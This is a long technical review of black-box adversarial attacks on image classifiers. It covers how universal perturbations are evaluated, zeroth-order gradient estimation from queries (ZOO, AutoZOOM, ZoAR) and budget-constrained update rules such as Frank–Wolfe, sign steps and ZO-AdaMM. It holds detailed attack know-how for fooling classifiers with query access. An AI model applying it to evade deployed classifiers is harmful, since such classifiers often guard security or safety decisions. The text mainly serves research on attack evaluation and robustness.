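In *Universal Decision-Based Black-Box Perturbations*, Hogan and Kailkhura (2018) test a label-only attack on a CIFAR-10 network using 1,000 random images. They call a 90% success rate optimal because the classifier is then essentially guessing at random, yet they also report 100% at larger distortion. The two results are compatible. A classifier reaches 90% when its output no longer depends on the image, whether it guesses or always gives the same answer. To reach 100%, its output must still depend on the image, since it has to avoid the original label every time. The 90% rate therefore marks a complete loss of information, and "optimal" is a misleading word for it.

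Making δ larger does not necessarily raise the success rate from 90% to 100%. If the attacker clips pixels to the valid range and every entry of δ is nonzero, a large enough multiple of δ turns every image into the same pattern of fully dark and fully bright values. The classifier then gives them all the same label, and the success rate falls back to about 90%.

If all the images come from one class, a perturbation can fool the classifier on every one of them by pushing them all to the same wrong label. Several universal attacks use such sets. Chen and colleagues ran one of their tests on ten ImageNet photographs of one bird species, the brambling. *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* crafts separate perturbations for the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 9, and Ye and colleagues use only the digit 1 for their MNIST test. A rate of 95% on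 one class may be a weaker result than 88% on ten. An attacker with one perturbation per class also has to know each image's class before choosing which to add.

### Crafting images and held-out images

A perturbation can fool a few crafting images without exploiting a weakness that all images share. Suppose each of n images lies at distance ε from a flat decision boundary, and the shortest perturbations that reach these boundaries are perpendicular to each other. Their sum has length ε√n and moves every image to its own boundary, because the other perturbations run parallel to that boundary. This length is 3.2ε for ten images and 32ε for 1,000, compared with about 55ε for random noise on CIFAR-10. An ASR of 100% on ten crafting images is therefore weak evidence that the perturbation will fool unseen images, whereas a high ASR on 1,000 at a small budget is much stronger evidence.

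In the 2017 experiments, which used 10,000 crafting images, the largest drop in fooling rate between crafting and validation images under the ℓ2 budget was from 86.9% to 84.5%. With fewer crafting images, the fooling rate depends heavily on the search method. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) compares perturbations crafted on the network AlexNet from a large set of ImageNet photographs with those crafted from 500. With the smaller set, the fooling rate of the 2017 algorithm fell from 84.3% to 48.7%, while that of a newer method, SGA, fell only from 97.0% to 94.9%.

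Willmott and colleagues follow the stricter practice. For untargeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they query only training images during the search, then measure the ASR on the correctly classified test images. Ye and colleagues measure it on the target images. This suits an attacker who has a fixed list of images to get past a classifier, but it does not test whether the perturbation is universal in the 2017 sense.

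### Which perturbation, and how many runs

A search produces many perturbations, and the last is not always the best. The AttackBench benchmark (Cinà et al.) records the best perturbation an attack finds within its query budget, whereas many software libraries return the last one. For a universal attack, recording the best one adds to the query count.

Choosing the best perturbation on the same images used to report its ASR also biases the reported rate upward. Suppose 20 perturbations all have a true ASR of 70%, and the attacker tests each on its own 100 fresh images. Each measured rate has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, and the highest of the 20 will be around 78% or 79%. If all 20 were tested on the same images, the results would be correlated and the bias smaller, but it would still favour the attacker. The attacker can avoid this bias by using a third set of images only to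 choose among perturbations.

Two runs of the same attack can also end differently, because the search draws its image batches and directions at random. Willmott and colleagues report the median of five attacks. A median is robust to one bad run but also hides it: for runs with success rates of 20%, 85%, 88%, 90% and 91%, the median is 88% and the mean about 75%. The best run, at 91%, is a fair estimate of what a persistent attacker could achieve, but only if the query count includes all five runs. With so few runs, a paper can list every rate.

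### Sampling error

An ASR on a held-out set is an estimate from a sample. If the images are independent draws and the true rate is p, the measured rate on n images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The familiar interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors fails on small samples. For 8 successes in 10 it runs from 55% to 105%, and for 10 in 10 it has no width at all. Wilson's interval for a binomial proportion avoids both problems. With p̂ for the measured rate and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

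( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ).

| Held-out images | Interval if 80% succeed | Interval if 100% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 94% | 72% to 100% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 96% to 100% |
| 1,000 | 77% to 82% | 99.6% to 100% |

Ten images are too few to tell an attack that works half the time from one that almost always works. In *New Insight of Variance reduce in Zero-Order Hard-Thresholding*, Yuan, de Vazelhes and colleagues (2026) craft universal perturbations for ten CIFAR-10 images of one class, limiting how many pixel values may change. Their success rate can change only in steps of ten percentage points, and they note that a lower loss does not always bring a higher success rate. *GRAPE* (2026), a per-image attack, computes its success curves from 50 images per dataset. With 50 images, a measured success rate of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of 67%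 to 89%.

These intervals account only for the random sampling of test images for one fixed δ, not for variation between runs. They do not apply to the images used to craft δ, because the search has already adapted δ to them.

When two attacks are tested on the same images, the comparison depends on the images where only one succeeds. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on 84 of 100 held-out images and the other on 74. The first might succeed on all 74 of those images and ten more. If the attacks were equally effective, a split that one-sided would occur by chance only about once in 500 tries. Alternatively, the first might succeed on 20 images where the second fails, and the second on 10 where the first fails. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten. The success rates are the same in both cases, so papers should publish the result for each image.

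### Three ways to report an attack

The simplest way to report results is to give the ASR at one budget r and one number of queries. Cinà and colleagues warn that the ASR is very sensitive to the chosen budget, and an attack that leads at one value may trail at another. The ASR also cannot distinguish between attacks that all reach 100%. For example, *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) compares two per-image attacks on the same 100 CIFAR-10 images. Both fool the classifier on every image, but the average perturbation size is 1.67 for one and 9.85 for the other, an established method called Square Attack. Square Attack has a different objective and stopping rule, which may explain part of the gap.

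It is better to report the success rate as a curve against the budget than at a single budget. For a universal attack with a hard constraint, each point on the curve strictly needs its own search. Finding one δ, rescaling it to several lengths and measuring the rate at each takes less computation. Hogan and Kailkhura plot success at various scales in this way. A rescaled perturbation may understate what the attack could do at the other budgets, because the best direction at one length need not be the best at another.

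Ye and colleagues plot the ASR against the number of queries. This shows which attack is faster and whether one stalls early, but only for a single r. Such plots can also leave out the queries used for tuning. Ye and colleagues tuned the learning rate, which sets the length of each step, separately for every method and dataset. In Chen and colleagues' test on the ten bramblings, one method ended with an objective value of 1,072 at the largest learning rate they list and 25 at the smallest. An attacker who cannot see inside the classifier has to run the search several times to find the right value, so the total number of queries may be several times the number on the horizontal axis. Tuning every method equally makes the comparison between them fair, but the plot can still understate how many queries an attacker needs.

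A third measure is the distortion of successful attacks. Chen and colleagues average the squared norm over successful attacks only, so an attack can get a better average by failing on hard images. Suppose ten images need perturbations of length 1 and ten others need length 3. An attack that fools only the easy ten has an average length of 1. An attack that fools all twenty, each with the shortest possible perturbation, has an average of 2 and looks worse. Taking the median over all images, with each failure counted as infinitely long, removes this advantage. The problem arises for the tanh form, where each image has its own pixel change, but not when one δ is added unaltered to every image, because its length is then always the same.

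Perturbation size also depends on when it is measured. In Chen and colleagues' per-image tests of the ZO-signSGD algorithm, the average squared norm was 23.00 when the attack first succeeded and 28.52 at the end of the run.

Average query counts can also mislead. *GRAPE* stops the count at the first query that fools the classifier and counts a failed attack as using the full query budget. This prevents an attack from looking fast because it fails on the hard images, but the average can then be far from the count for any image. With a budget of 2,000 queries, an attack that fools half the images after 100 queries each and never fools the rest has an average of 1,050.

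### A reporting checklist

1. Give the formula for the success rate and the classifier's accuracy before the attack. For a targeted attack, state which images the count leaves out.
2. State how many images of each class the count includes, and the rate that a single constant label would achieve on them.
3. Report crafting and held-out rates separately. Choose the best perturbation and the learning rate on images outside the held-out set.
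4. State the norm, the pixel scale and the variable that the budget limits.
5. Report every run, or the median with the lowest and highest, and give a binomial interval for each held-out rate.
6. Show the success rate against queries for more than one budget, and list the queries spent on tuning and on checking candidates.
7. Put the success rate beside any average distortion or query count, and explain how the average treats failures.

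## Estimating a gradient from queries

The gradient gives the slope of the loss with respect to each of the perturbation's d pixel values, and a small step against it lowers the loss fastest. A score-based attacker can't compute the gradient, so they approximate it from differences between loss values. This approximation is called a zeroth-order gradient estimate.

Let w be the vector the attacker searches over, which is the arctanh variable in some attacks and δ itself in others. Let ℓᵢ(w) be the loss on image i, and L(w) the average loss over the n crafting images.

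### The two-point estimate

The attacker draws a random direction u with d entries and picks a small step μ. They query the loss at w + μu and at w − μu, divide the difference by 2μ, and multiply u by the result:

ĝ = ( L(w + μu) − L(w − μu) ) / (2μ) · u.

Over a short distance the loss is nearly linear, so L(w ± μu) ≈ L(w) ± μ(u·∇L), where u·∇L is the slope along u. The difference between the two losses is then about 2μ(u·∇L), and the estimate is about (u·∇L)u. The estimate points along u if the loss increases in that direction and along −u if it decreases.

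For a two-dimensional example, take L(w) = w₁² + 2w₂² at w = (1, 1), where the gradient is (2, 4). Let μ = 0.1 and let each entry of u be +1 or −1.

| u | L(w + μu) | L(w − μu) | Slope along u | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3.63 | 2.43 | 6 | (6, 6) |
| (1, −1) | 2.83 | 3.23 | −2 | (−2, 2) |
| (−1, 1) | 3.23 | 2.83 | 2 | (−2, 2) |
| (−1, −1) | 2.43 | 3.63 | −6 | (6, 6) |

No single estimate is close to the gradient, and (−2, 2) has the wrong sign in its first entry, but the average of the estimates is exactly the gradient, (2, 4). A small step against any one of them lowers the loss, because the inner product of (u·∇L)u with the gradient is (u·∇L)², which is never negative.

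The same thing happens in d dimensions. If gⱼ is the j-th entry of the gradient, the j-th entry of the estimate is uⱼ²gⱼ plus a cross term uⱼuₖgₖ for every other entry k. When the entries of u are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1, the first term averages to gⱼ and the cross terms average to zero. The d − 1 cross terms are the noise in each entry.

### Which directions to draw

*Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) lists four common choices for u: independent Gaussian entries, random signs as in the example, a uniformly random point on the unit sphere, and a coordinate direction picked at random. Unit-sphere and coordinate directions have length 1, so the mean square of each entry is 1/d, and the attacker has to multiply the estimate by d to correct its scale.

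| Direction | Factor | Expected squared error of one estimate, for small μ |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | (d + 1)‖∇L‖² |
| Random signs | 1 | (d − 1)‖∇L‖² |
| Unit sphere | d | (d − 1)‖∇L‖² |
| One random coordinate | d | (d − 1)‖∇L‖² |

Averaging q independent estimates divides the squared error by q. Ye and colleagues use 55 Gaussian directions on CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, so the squared error is 3,073/55 ≈ 56 times the squared length of the gradient. The error is typically 7.5 times as long as the gradient, and the angle between the estimate and the gradient is about 82 degrees. On MNIST, where they use 28 directions, the angle is about 79 degrees.

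An attack can still make progress with such estimates, because nearly all of the error is perpendicular to the gradient, and a small step in a perpendicular direction hardly changes the loss. However, the steps have to stay short, because the curvature of the loss matters over a long step. The perpendicular part of each step also uses up some of the ℓ2 budget.

Gaussian and unit-sphere directions behave almost identically in high dimensions, since a Gaussian vector has a length close to √d. Chen, Liu and colleagues chose the sphere for ZO-AdaMM because it keeps the gradient estimate bounded, which their convergence proof requires. They also show that, with high probability, the estimate's largest entry grows like √d, up to a logarithmic factor, rather than d. The practical difference is how far a given μ moves the input. With μ = 0.001 on CIFAR-10, a unit-sphere direction probes the loss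 at a distance of 0.001 and a Gaussian one at about 0.055, so a μ from one paper may not suit another.

Coordinate directions have an advantage only when the attacker goes through all of them. The d slopes together then give the gradient with no random error. Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues bound the error of random directions and of a full coordinate pass, and only the bound for random directions contains a multiple of ‖∇L‖² that grows with d. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019) make a similar distinction in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, where Gaussian and sphere estimates meet the accuracy conditions only with some probability at each iteration.

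*A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* draws q random directions that are perpendicular to one another, so that no query repeats part of what another measured. This lowers the expected squared error from ((d − 1)/q)‖∇L‖² to (d/q − 1)‖∇L‖². The error halves at q = d/2, but falls by only 2% for 55 directions out of 3,072, because random directions in so many dimensions are already nearly perpendicular. The gain is therefore large only when q is a sizeable fraction of d.

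### The step μ and the smoothed loss

The average of the estimate equals the gradient of L only in the limit as μ goes to zero. For any μ > 0, it equals the gradient of the smoothed loss L_μ(w), which is the average of L over points near w. With unit-sphere directions, these points fill a ball of radius μ around w, and with Gaussian directions, they follow a Gaussian distribution centered at w. Chen, Liu and colleagues describe the estimate as biased for L and unbiased for L_μ.

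The finite-difference estimate is biased near the kink in the hinged loss. Suppose one image's loss along a line is max(t, 0) and the current point is t = −0.05, just past the decision boundary, where the true slope is zero. With μ = 0.1, the attacker compares the losses at 0.05 and −0.15 and estimates the slope as (0.05 − 0)/0.2 = 0.25. This is the average slope over that interval, a quarter of which lies on the rising part of the loss. The bias helps here because an image that the attacker has only just fooled still contributes to the update, so it is less likely to cross back over the boundary.

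A very small μ removes the bias but amplifies any inaccuracy in the scores. Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues warn that noise in the system can then swamp the difference between the two loss values. Suppose the gradient on CIFAR-10 has length 1. The slope along a typical unit direction is about 1/√3,072 = 0.018, so with μ = 0.001 the two losses differ by 0.000036. If rounding leaves only four correct decimals in the loss, the attacker sees either no difference or a difference of 0.0001, which gives an estimated slope of 0.05. With μ = 0.05 the difference is 0.0018, and four decimals are enough.

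The formula so far is a central difference, with one query on each side of w. A forward difference uses ( L(w + μu) − L(w) )/μ instead. In the example it gives 6.3 for u = (1, 1), where the true slope is 6, because the loss curves upwards. For u = (−1, −1) the forward slope is −5.7, so the two gradient estimates are (6.3, 6.3) and (5.7, 5.7), and their errors cancel when averaged. If each direction is as likely as its opposite, forward and central differences have exactly the same average, and the only difference is that the forward version is noisier. Forward differences along the coordinates don't use the opposite directions, so their error remains, and they give (2.1, 4.2) in the example.

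The forward difference takes q + 1 queries per image, because all q directions share the query at w, while the central difference takes 2q. With 110 queries per image, the attacker can use 109 forward directions or 55 central ones. Using 109 directions almost halves the variance of the estimate, which usually helps more than removing the small error due to curvature. With a single direction, both methods take two queries, so the central difference is better.

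### Images and directions: two sources of noise

A universal attack has a second source of noise. Querying all n crafting images for every direction is expensive, so the attacker normally samples a mini-batch B of m images and averages over both images and directions:

ĝ = (1/(mq)) Σ_{i ∈ B} Σⱼ ( ℓᵢ(w + μuⱼ) − ℓᵢ(w − μuⱼ) ) / (2μ) · uⱼ, with j running from 1 to q.

Let σ² be the average squared distance between one image's gradient and the gradient of L. It is larger when the images respond more differently to a change in w. If the attacker drew the m images independently and knew their exact gradients, the expected squared error would be σ²/m. This error is the image noise. Using more directions does not reduce it, and the direction noise adds to it.

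In the formula above, all images share the same q directions. The attacker could instead draw q fresh directions for each image at no extra cost in queries, because each image needs its own queries either way. For Gaussian directions and small μ, the expected squared errors are

- shared directions: ((d + 1)/q) (‖∇L‖² + σ²/m) + σ²/m
- separate directions: ((d + 1)/(mq)) (‖∇L‖² + σ²) + σ²/m

With d = 3,072, m = 70 and q = 55, the errors in units of ‖∇L‖² are:

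| σ² / ‖∇L‖² | Image noise alone | Shared directions | Separate directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 56 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 64 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 137 | 82 |

Drawing separate directions for each image is never worse than sharing one set, and it is about 70 times better if all images have the same gradient, since the batch then provides 3,850 directions instead of 55. Ye and colleagues define their estimator with one shared set, while Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues draw a direction for each image. A shared set saves memory, because the attacker stores q random vectors instead of mq. This can matter for a method that reuses its directions from one step to the next and so may need to store them.

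In both versions, the direction noise is at least (d + 1)/q ≈ 56 times the image noise, however much the images differ. For an attacker using 55 directions, most of the error therefore comes from not knowing the gradient, and sampling images adds very little.

Both kinds of noise can persist to the end of the search. The direction noise is proportional to ‖∇L‖², which goes to zero at an unconstrained minimum, so the estimates become more accurate as the attack converges. Ye and colleagues point out that this doesn't happen under a hard constraint, because the best w usually lies on the edge of the budget, where the gradient is not zero and the loss would keep falling if the limit were looser. They therefore use variance-reduced estimators, which correct an earlier estimate instead of starting afresh.

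### What one estimate costs

The query counts below are for the image sets and batch sizes used by Ye and colleagues, who attack 1,131 MNIST images of the digit 1 and 45,628 CIFAR-10 images.

| Estimate | Queries | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coordinates, all images, central | 2nd | 1,773,408 | 280,338,432 |
| All coordinates, all images, forward | n(d + 1) | 887,835 | 140,214,844 |
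| Mini-batch, central | 2mq | 1,848 (m = 33, q = 28) | 7,700 (m = 70, q = 55) |
| Mini-batch, forward | m(q + 1) | 957 | 3,920 |

At a thousand queries per second, the full central-difference pass on CIFAR-10 would take more than three days and give the attacker a nearly exact gradient for a single step. The mini-batch estimate takes eight seconds. With the queries needed for the full pass, the attacker could instead take about 36,000 rough steps, each starting from where the last one ended. A variance-reduced method that compares the same batch at two successive points uses 15,400 queries for each such step.

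With a fixed number of queries and separate directions for each image, a single estimate is most accurate when the attacker uses as many images as possible and one direction for each, because the direction noise depends only on the product mq, while the image noise keeps falling as the number of images m grows. With shared directions, there is a trade-off between images and directions. For mq = 3,850 on CIFAR-10, the error formula is lowest when m is about 1.1 times σ/‖∇L‖, where σ is the typical distance of an image's gradient from the average gradient and ‖∇L‖ is the length of the average gradient. A batch of 70 images would be the best choice only if σ were about 60 times ‖∇L‖.

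The choice of variable also affects how many queries the attack needs. The arctanh variable can hardly move black pixels, so the gradient with respect to it is almost zero at any pixel that is black in every MNIST image. The estimate ĝ is still noisy at these pixels, because each entry is the slope multiplied by uⱼ. Under a bound on ‖w‖₂, this noise uses up budget while barely changing any image. The attacker knows the crafting images, so they can find these pixels without queries and leave them out of u, which lowers d.

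### ZOO and AutoZOOM

These estimators were first used in attacks on single images, where there is no image noise and a full central-difference pass takes 2d queries. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) attacked Inception-v3, an ImageNet network with 268,203 input values, so one full gradient would have taken 536,406 queries. Their attack instead uses 256 queries per step. It picks 128 coordinates at random, estimates the slope along each by a central difference with μ = 0.0001, and updates only those coordinates.

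In untargeted tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, ZOO and a strong white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner both fooled the classifier on every image. ZOO's perturbations were slightly larger, with an average ℓ2 size of 1.50 against 1.48 on MNIST and 0.20 against 0.18 on CIFAR-10. Attacks that trained a copy of the target network and ran Carlini and Wagner's method on the copy succeeded on 33% of MNIST images and 25% of CIFAR-10 images. So by 2017, slopes estimated from scores could replace the real gradient when attacking a single small image, if the number of queries was not limited.

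Chen, Zhang and colleagues also encountered the problem with black pixels. On MNIST, the tanh form made their estimated gradients vanish near the ends of the pixel range, so they searched over pixel values directly and projected them back into the valid range. On CIFAR-10, where fewer pixels are near the ends, the tanh form converged faster.

To shrink the search space for ImageNet, the attacker searches over a pattern of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours (3,072 values) and enlarges it to 299 × 299 by interpolation before adding it to the image. With a limit of 1,500 steps, or 384,000 queries per image, the attack succeeded on 88.9% of the images, with perturbations about three times as large as the white-box attack's. One hard targeted attack, from "bagel" to "grand piano", succeeded only when the pattern grew in stages to 128 × 128.

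*AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) keeps the smaller search space but replaces the coordinates with random directions on the unit sphere. Until the first success, it uses one direction and a forward difference, so each step takes two queries. A decoder turns the small pattern into a full-sized perturbation, using either interpolation or the second half of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. The pattern had 196 values on MNIST, a quarter as many as the image, and 192 on CIFAR-10, a sixteenth as many.

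In targeted attacks on 50 images per dataset, AutoZOOM with the autoencoder needed an average of 510 queries to reach its first success on MNIST and 259 on CIFAR-10. Tu and colleagues report that this is 98.6% and 99.0% fewer queries than ZOO, but they compare with ZOO at its slowest setting. With the same penalty constant as AutoZOOM, ZOO needed 13,325 and 10,015 queries, so the reductions are 96% and 97%. On CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM's perturbations at first success were also about 40% larger per pixel than ZOO's.

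ZOO searched the same reduced space in this comparison, so the saving must come from AutoZOOM's estimator and how it spends its queries. A likely reason is that AutoZOOM makes 128 updates with the 256 queries ZOO uses for one. The error formulas alone don't explain the saving, since a random coordinate is as accurate on average as a random direction. Measured separately, the smaller space cut queries by 35–40% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and by at least 95% on ImageNet. The reduction on CIFAR-10 is far smaller than the sixteenfold drop in dimension might suggest, perhaps because a small pattern can't express the best perturbations. A universal attack can shrink its space in the same way, or by repeating one small tile across the image.

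Tu and colleagues also multiply the slope by q instead of d. As they argue, this makes the error independent of the dimension, but the squared error is still about ‖∇L‖², the same as for an estimate of zero. For 55 unit-sphere directions on CIFAR-10, even the best possible factor only lowers it to 0.98‖∇L‖². The smaller factor shortens the estimate but doesn't change its direction, and the length matters little because their update rule, Adam, rescales each entry by its recent size.

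### Reusing queries

The forward difference uses a query on L(w) only to get a value to subtract. Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, show that this value acts like a baseline in reinforcement learning, which reduces the noise in an estimate without changing its average. They prove that the best baseline for unit-sphere directions is the smoothed loss, and they estimate it by averaging recent loss values. In the two-dimensional example, the average loss over the four points w + μu is 3.03. Subtracting 3.03 instead of L(w) = 3 changes the forward slopes from 6.3 and −1.7 to their exact values, 6 and −2, and saves the query at w.

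Their algorithm, ZoAR, also reuses the queries from the last few iterations in each new estimate. The older queries measure the loss around earlier points, so the estimate lags behind, but it averages over many more directions. Qiu and colleagues tested ZoAR on a per-image attack against an MNIST network. With the ZO-AdaMM update rule, it needed 5.9 times fewer iterations to succeed than the ordinary estimate (1,100 against 6,530 on average). With a newer update rule, it needed 2.7 times fewer. Using the averaged baseline without the old queries about halved the number of iterations in both cases.

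These factors may not carry over to a universal attack, because the test had no noise from sampling images. Qiu and colleagues' error bound contains the variance of the loss between random samples, which in a universal attack are mini-batches, divided by μ². If the stored queries come from batches whose average losses differ by 0.5, then with μ = 0.001 a common baseline can leave spurious slopes of several hundred. An attacker could avoid this by keeping a separate running average for each crafting image, so that every loss value has a baseline from the same image.

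## Update rules that respect the budget

The estimated gradient g at the current vector w gives the attacker a direction, and an update rule turns that direction into a new perturbation of length at most r. The rule works the same way whether w is the pixel change δ or the arctanh variable, and attackers still use both. *Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization with Direction Aggregation and Variance Reduction* (2026), which spreads the search over several machines, limits the arctanh variable in an attack with one perturbation per CIFAR-10 class.

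### The projected step and the Frank–Wolfe step

Projected gradient descent takes a step of size α against the gradient and then moves to the nearest allowed point:

w′ = w − αg, and if ‖w′‖ > r, multiply w′ by r/‖w′‖.

The allowed set is the ℓ2 ball, which contains every vector of length at most r. Projection shortens any longer vector to length r, as in the 2017 algorithm.

The Frank–Wolfe step never leaves the ball. The attacker replaces the loss with its linear approximation at w, finds the allowed point s where this approximation is lowest, and moves part of the way there:

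s = −r·g/‖g‖, then w_new = (1 − γ)w + γs, with γ between 0 and 1.

A weighted average of two points in the ball is also in the ball, so the attacker doesn't need to project. *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022), a survey of these algorithms, describes the step as moving towards an extreme point but not beyond it.

In this example, the budget is r = 5, the point is w = (4, 0) and the gradient is g = (−3, −4), which has length 5. The last column gives g·w, the part of the linearised loss that depends on w. Its lowest value in the ball is −25.

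| | Intermediate vector | New w | Length | g·w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (4, 0) | 4 | −12 |
| Projected step, α = 1 | w′ = (7, 4), length 8.06 | (4.34, 2.48) | 5 | −22.9 |
| Frank–Wolfe step, γ = 0.5 | s = (3, 4), length 5 | (3.5, 2) | 4.03 | −18.5 |

Both new points lie on the same line through the origin, because (3.5, 2) is half of (7, 4). This always happens when the step sizes match. For any γ below 1, a Frank–Wolfe step is a gradient step with α = γr/((1 − γ)‖g‖), followed by multiplying the whole vector by 1 − γ. On an ℓ2 ball, the two rules therefore give w the same direction and differ only in its length. Frank–Wolfe shortens w after every gradient step, while projection shortens it only when it has left the ball.

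This difference matters when the gradient estimates are noisy. With 55 random directions on CIFAR-10, an estimate lies about 82 degrees from the true gradient. The point s still has length r, but its component in the useful direction is only 0.13r, and the rest points somewhere different each time. Since w is a weighted average of all past points s, these random parts largely cancel. If the true gradient stayed the same and γ were 0.01, the length of w would settle near 0.15r, leaving about 85% of the budget unused. A projected search under the same conditions would keep lengthening w until it reached the edge of the ball. The Frank–Wolfe attacker can rescale w to length r at the end, which takes no queries, or reduce the noise in g during the search, as Ye and colleagues do.

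The point s also provides a convergence test, the Frank–Wolfe gap, which Ye and colleagues use in their analysis. The gap is the drop in the linearised loss from w to s, g·w + r‖g‖, which is −12 + 25 = 13 in the example. It is zero only if the gradient is zero or w has length r and points exactly against the gradient. An attacker who has only gradient estimates can't rely on this test, because in the CIFAR-10 setting noise makes g about 7.5 times too long, so the gap looks large even at a solution.

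### Projection is already cheap

Papers usually justify Frank–Wolfe methods by how much computation projection takes. Ye and colleagues give the example of matrices with a bounded nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), where projection takes a full singular value decomposition but the Frank–Wolfe step needs only the largest singular value and its two singular vectors.

Avoiding projection saves an attacker no noticeable computation when the budget is an ℓ2 ball. Combettes and Pokutta (2021), in *Complexity of Linear Minimization and Projection on Some Sets*, compared the computation needed for linear minimization and projection on six kinds of set. For the ℓ2 ball, both have a closed formula and take a number of operations proportional to d, and Combettes and Pokutta conclude that neither has a significant advantage. Each computes the length of one vector and rescales it, which is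 about 6,000 multiplications for a CIFAR-10 image. A single query runs the whole classifier, which takes far more arithmetic, and an update needs thousands of queries.

Combettes and Pokutta compare only the computation per step, so Frank–Wolfe could still be better if it needed fewer steps. *Smoothness of the Feasible Set Does Not Accelerate Linear-Oracle Methods* (2026) cites a 1966 result that, on strongly convex sets such as the ℓ2 ball, Frank–Wolfe's error shrinks by a constant factor per step as long as the gradient stays away from zero. This condition usually holds under a hard budget, where the best w lies on the edge of the ball. But the result assumes a convex loss and exact gradients, and a black-box attack on a neural network has neither. For smooth non-convex losses with exact gradients, the general guarantee is that the Frank–Wolfe gap falls in proportion to 1/√T after T steps.

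### Sign steps

Some attacks keep only the sign of each entry of the gradient estimate:

w ← w − α·sign(g).

ZO-signSGD updates w using only the sign of each entry in the gradient estimate, so every entry of w moves by exactly α and the step always has length α√d. Liu, Chen and colleagues introduced the method in *signSGD via Zeroth-Order Oracle* (2019). They argue that signs suit gradient estimates because a few entries with extreme noise can't dominate the update. ZO-NES adds a projection after the sign step. Its name comes from natural evolution strategies, the source of its original gradient estimator.

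The sign step is the natural choice for an ℓ∞ cap because −ε·sign(g), where g is the gradient and ε is the cap, minimises the linearised loss within the ℓ∞ ball. Under an ℓ2 budget it is less effective, because it changes every pixel by the same amount regardless of how much each one affects the loss. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, a sign step lowers the linearised loss by about 80% as much as a step of the same ℓ2 length straight against the gradient.

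Sign methods also tend to get close to a solution without reaching it. One reason is their fixed step size. If the loss is t² and the attacker starts at t = 0.25 with α = 0.1, the search moves to 0.15, then 0.05, and then alternates between −0.05 and 0.05 forever. An ordinary gradient step gets shorter as the slope flattens, and with the same α it would multiply t by 0.8 each time. Reducing α over time solves this.

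The other reason is that the average of the signs can differ from the sign of the average. Suppose that raising one pixel by one unit increases the loss by 1 on each of nine images and lowers it by 19 on the tenth. The average slope is (9 − 19)/10 = −1, so the attacker should raise the pixel. If each sign step uses one randomly chosen image, nine steps in ten lower the pixel on average. The search therefore drifts in the wrong direction at any step size. Ordinary gradient steps would move the pixel the right way on average, because the step on the tenth image would be 19 times as large as the step on any other.

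The convergence bound of Liu and colleagues reflects this. With m images and q directions per estimate, the error after T steps is at most of the order of

√(d/T) + √(d/m) + d/√(mq).

Only the first term shrinks as the search goes on. The second disappears if every step uses each crafting image exactly once, but the third, which comes from the random directions, remains.

Chen and colleagues' tests of single-image attacks give some evidence of the problem. The squared-norm term should shrink the perturbation once an attack succeeds, but with ZO-signSGD the average squared norm rose by about a quarter between the first success and the end of the run. With ZO-SGD, which takes ordinary gradient steps, it fell slightly, from 38.36 to 37.85.

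### ZO-AdaMM line by line

Chen and colleagues designed ZO-AdaMM to combine the noise resistance of sign steps with the accuracy of ordinary steps. It adapts AdaMM, a family of neural-network optimisers that includes Adam, to estimated gradients. In the list below, h and v are running averages with one entry per pixel value, and squares, roots, maxima and divisions apply to each entry separately.

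1. Estimate the gradient g at the current w.
2. Update the momentum: h ← β₁h + (1 − β₁)g.
3. Update the squared-gradient average: v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².
4. Keep the largest value so far: v̂ ← max(v̂, v).
5. Take the scaled step: w′ = w − α·h/√v̂.
6. Project: choose the allowed w that minimises Σⱼ √v̂ⱼ (wⱼ − w′ⱼ)².

Here are two iterations for two pixel values, starting from averages close to zero and using Chen and colleagues' settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.3.

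| Iteration | g | h | v | v̂ | h/√v̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (0.20, 0.10) | (2.80, 0.70) | (2.80, 0.70) | (0.12, 0.12) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | (0.08, 0.19) | (1.54, 0.91) | (2.80, 0.91) | (0.05, 0.20) |

After one estimate, both pixels move equally far, as in a sign step. After two, the first pixel moves only a quarter as far as the second, because the first pixel's two estimates have opposite signs.

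The momentum in line 2 reduces noise without extra queries. If the gradient barely changes from one iteration to the next, the variance of h is (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁) times that of a single estimate. With β₁ = 0.9 this is 1/19, as if the attacker had averaged 19 estimates. But h lags behind when the gradient changes.

Lines 3 to 5 give each pixel its own step size. Optimisers with exact gradients typically use β₂ above 0.9, but Chen and colleagues found that values between 0.3 and 0.5 worked better. With β₂ = 0.3, the newest estimate makes up 70% of v, so the step is closer to a sign step. If both β₁ and β₂ are zero and the attacker skips line 4, ZO-AdaMM becomes ZO-signSGD. Because v̂ never falls, one very wrong estimate can permanently reduce a pixel's step size.

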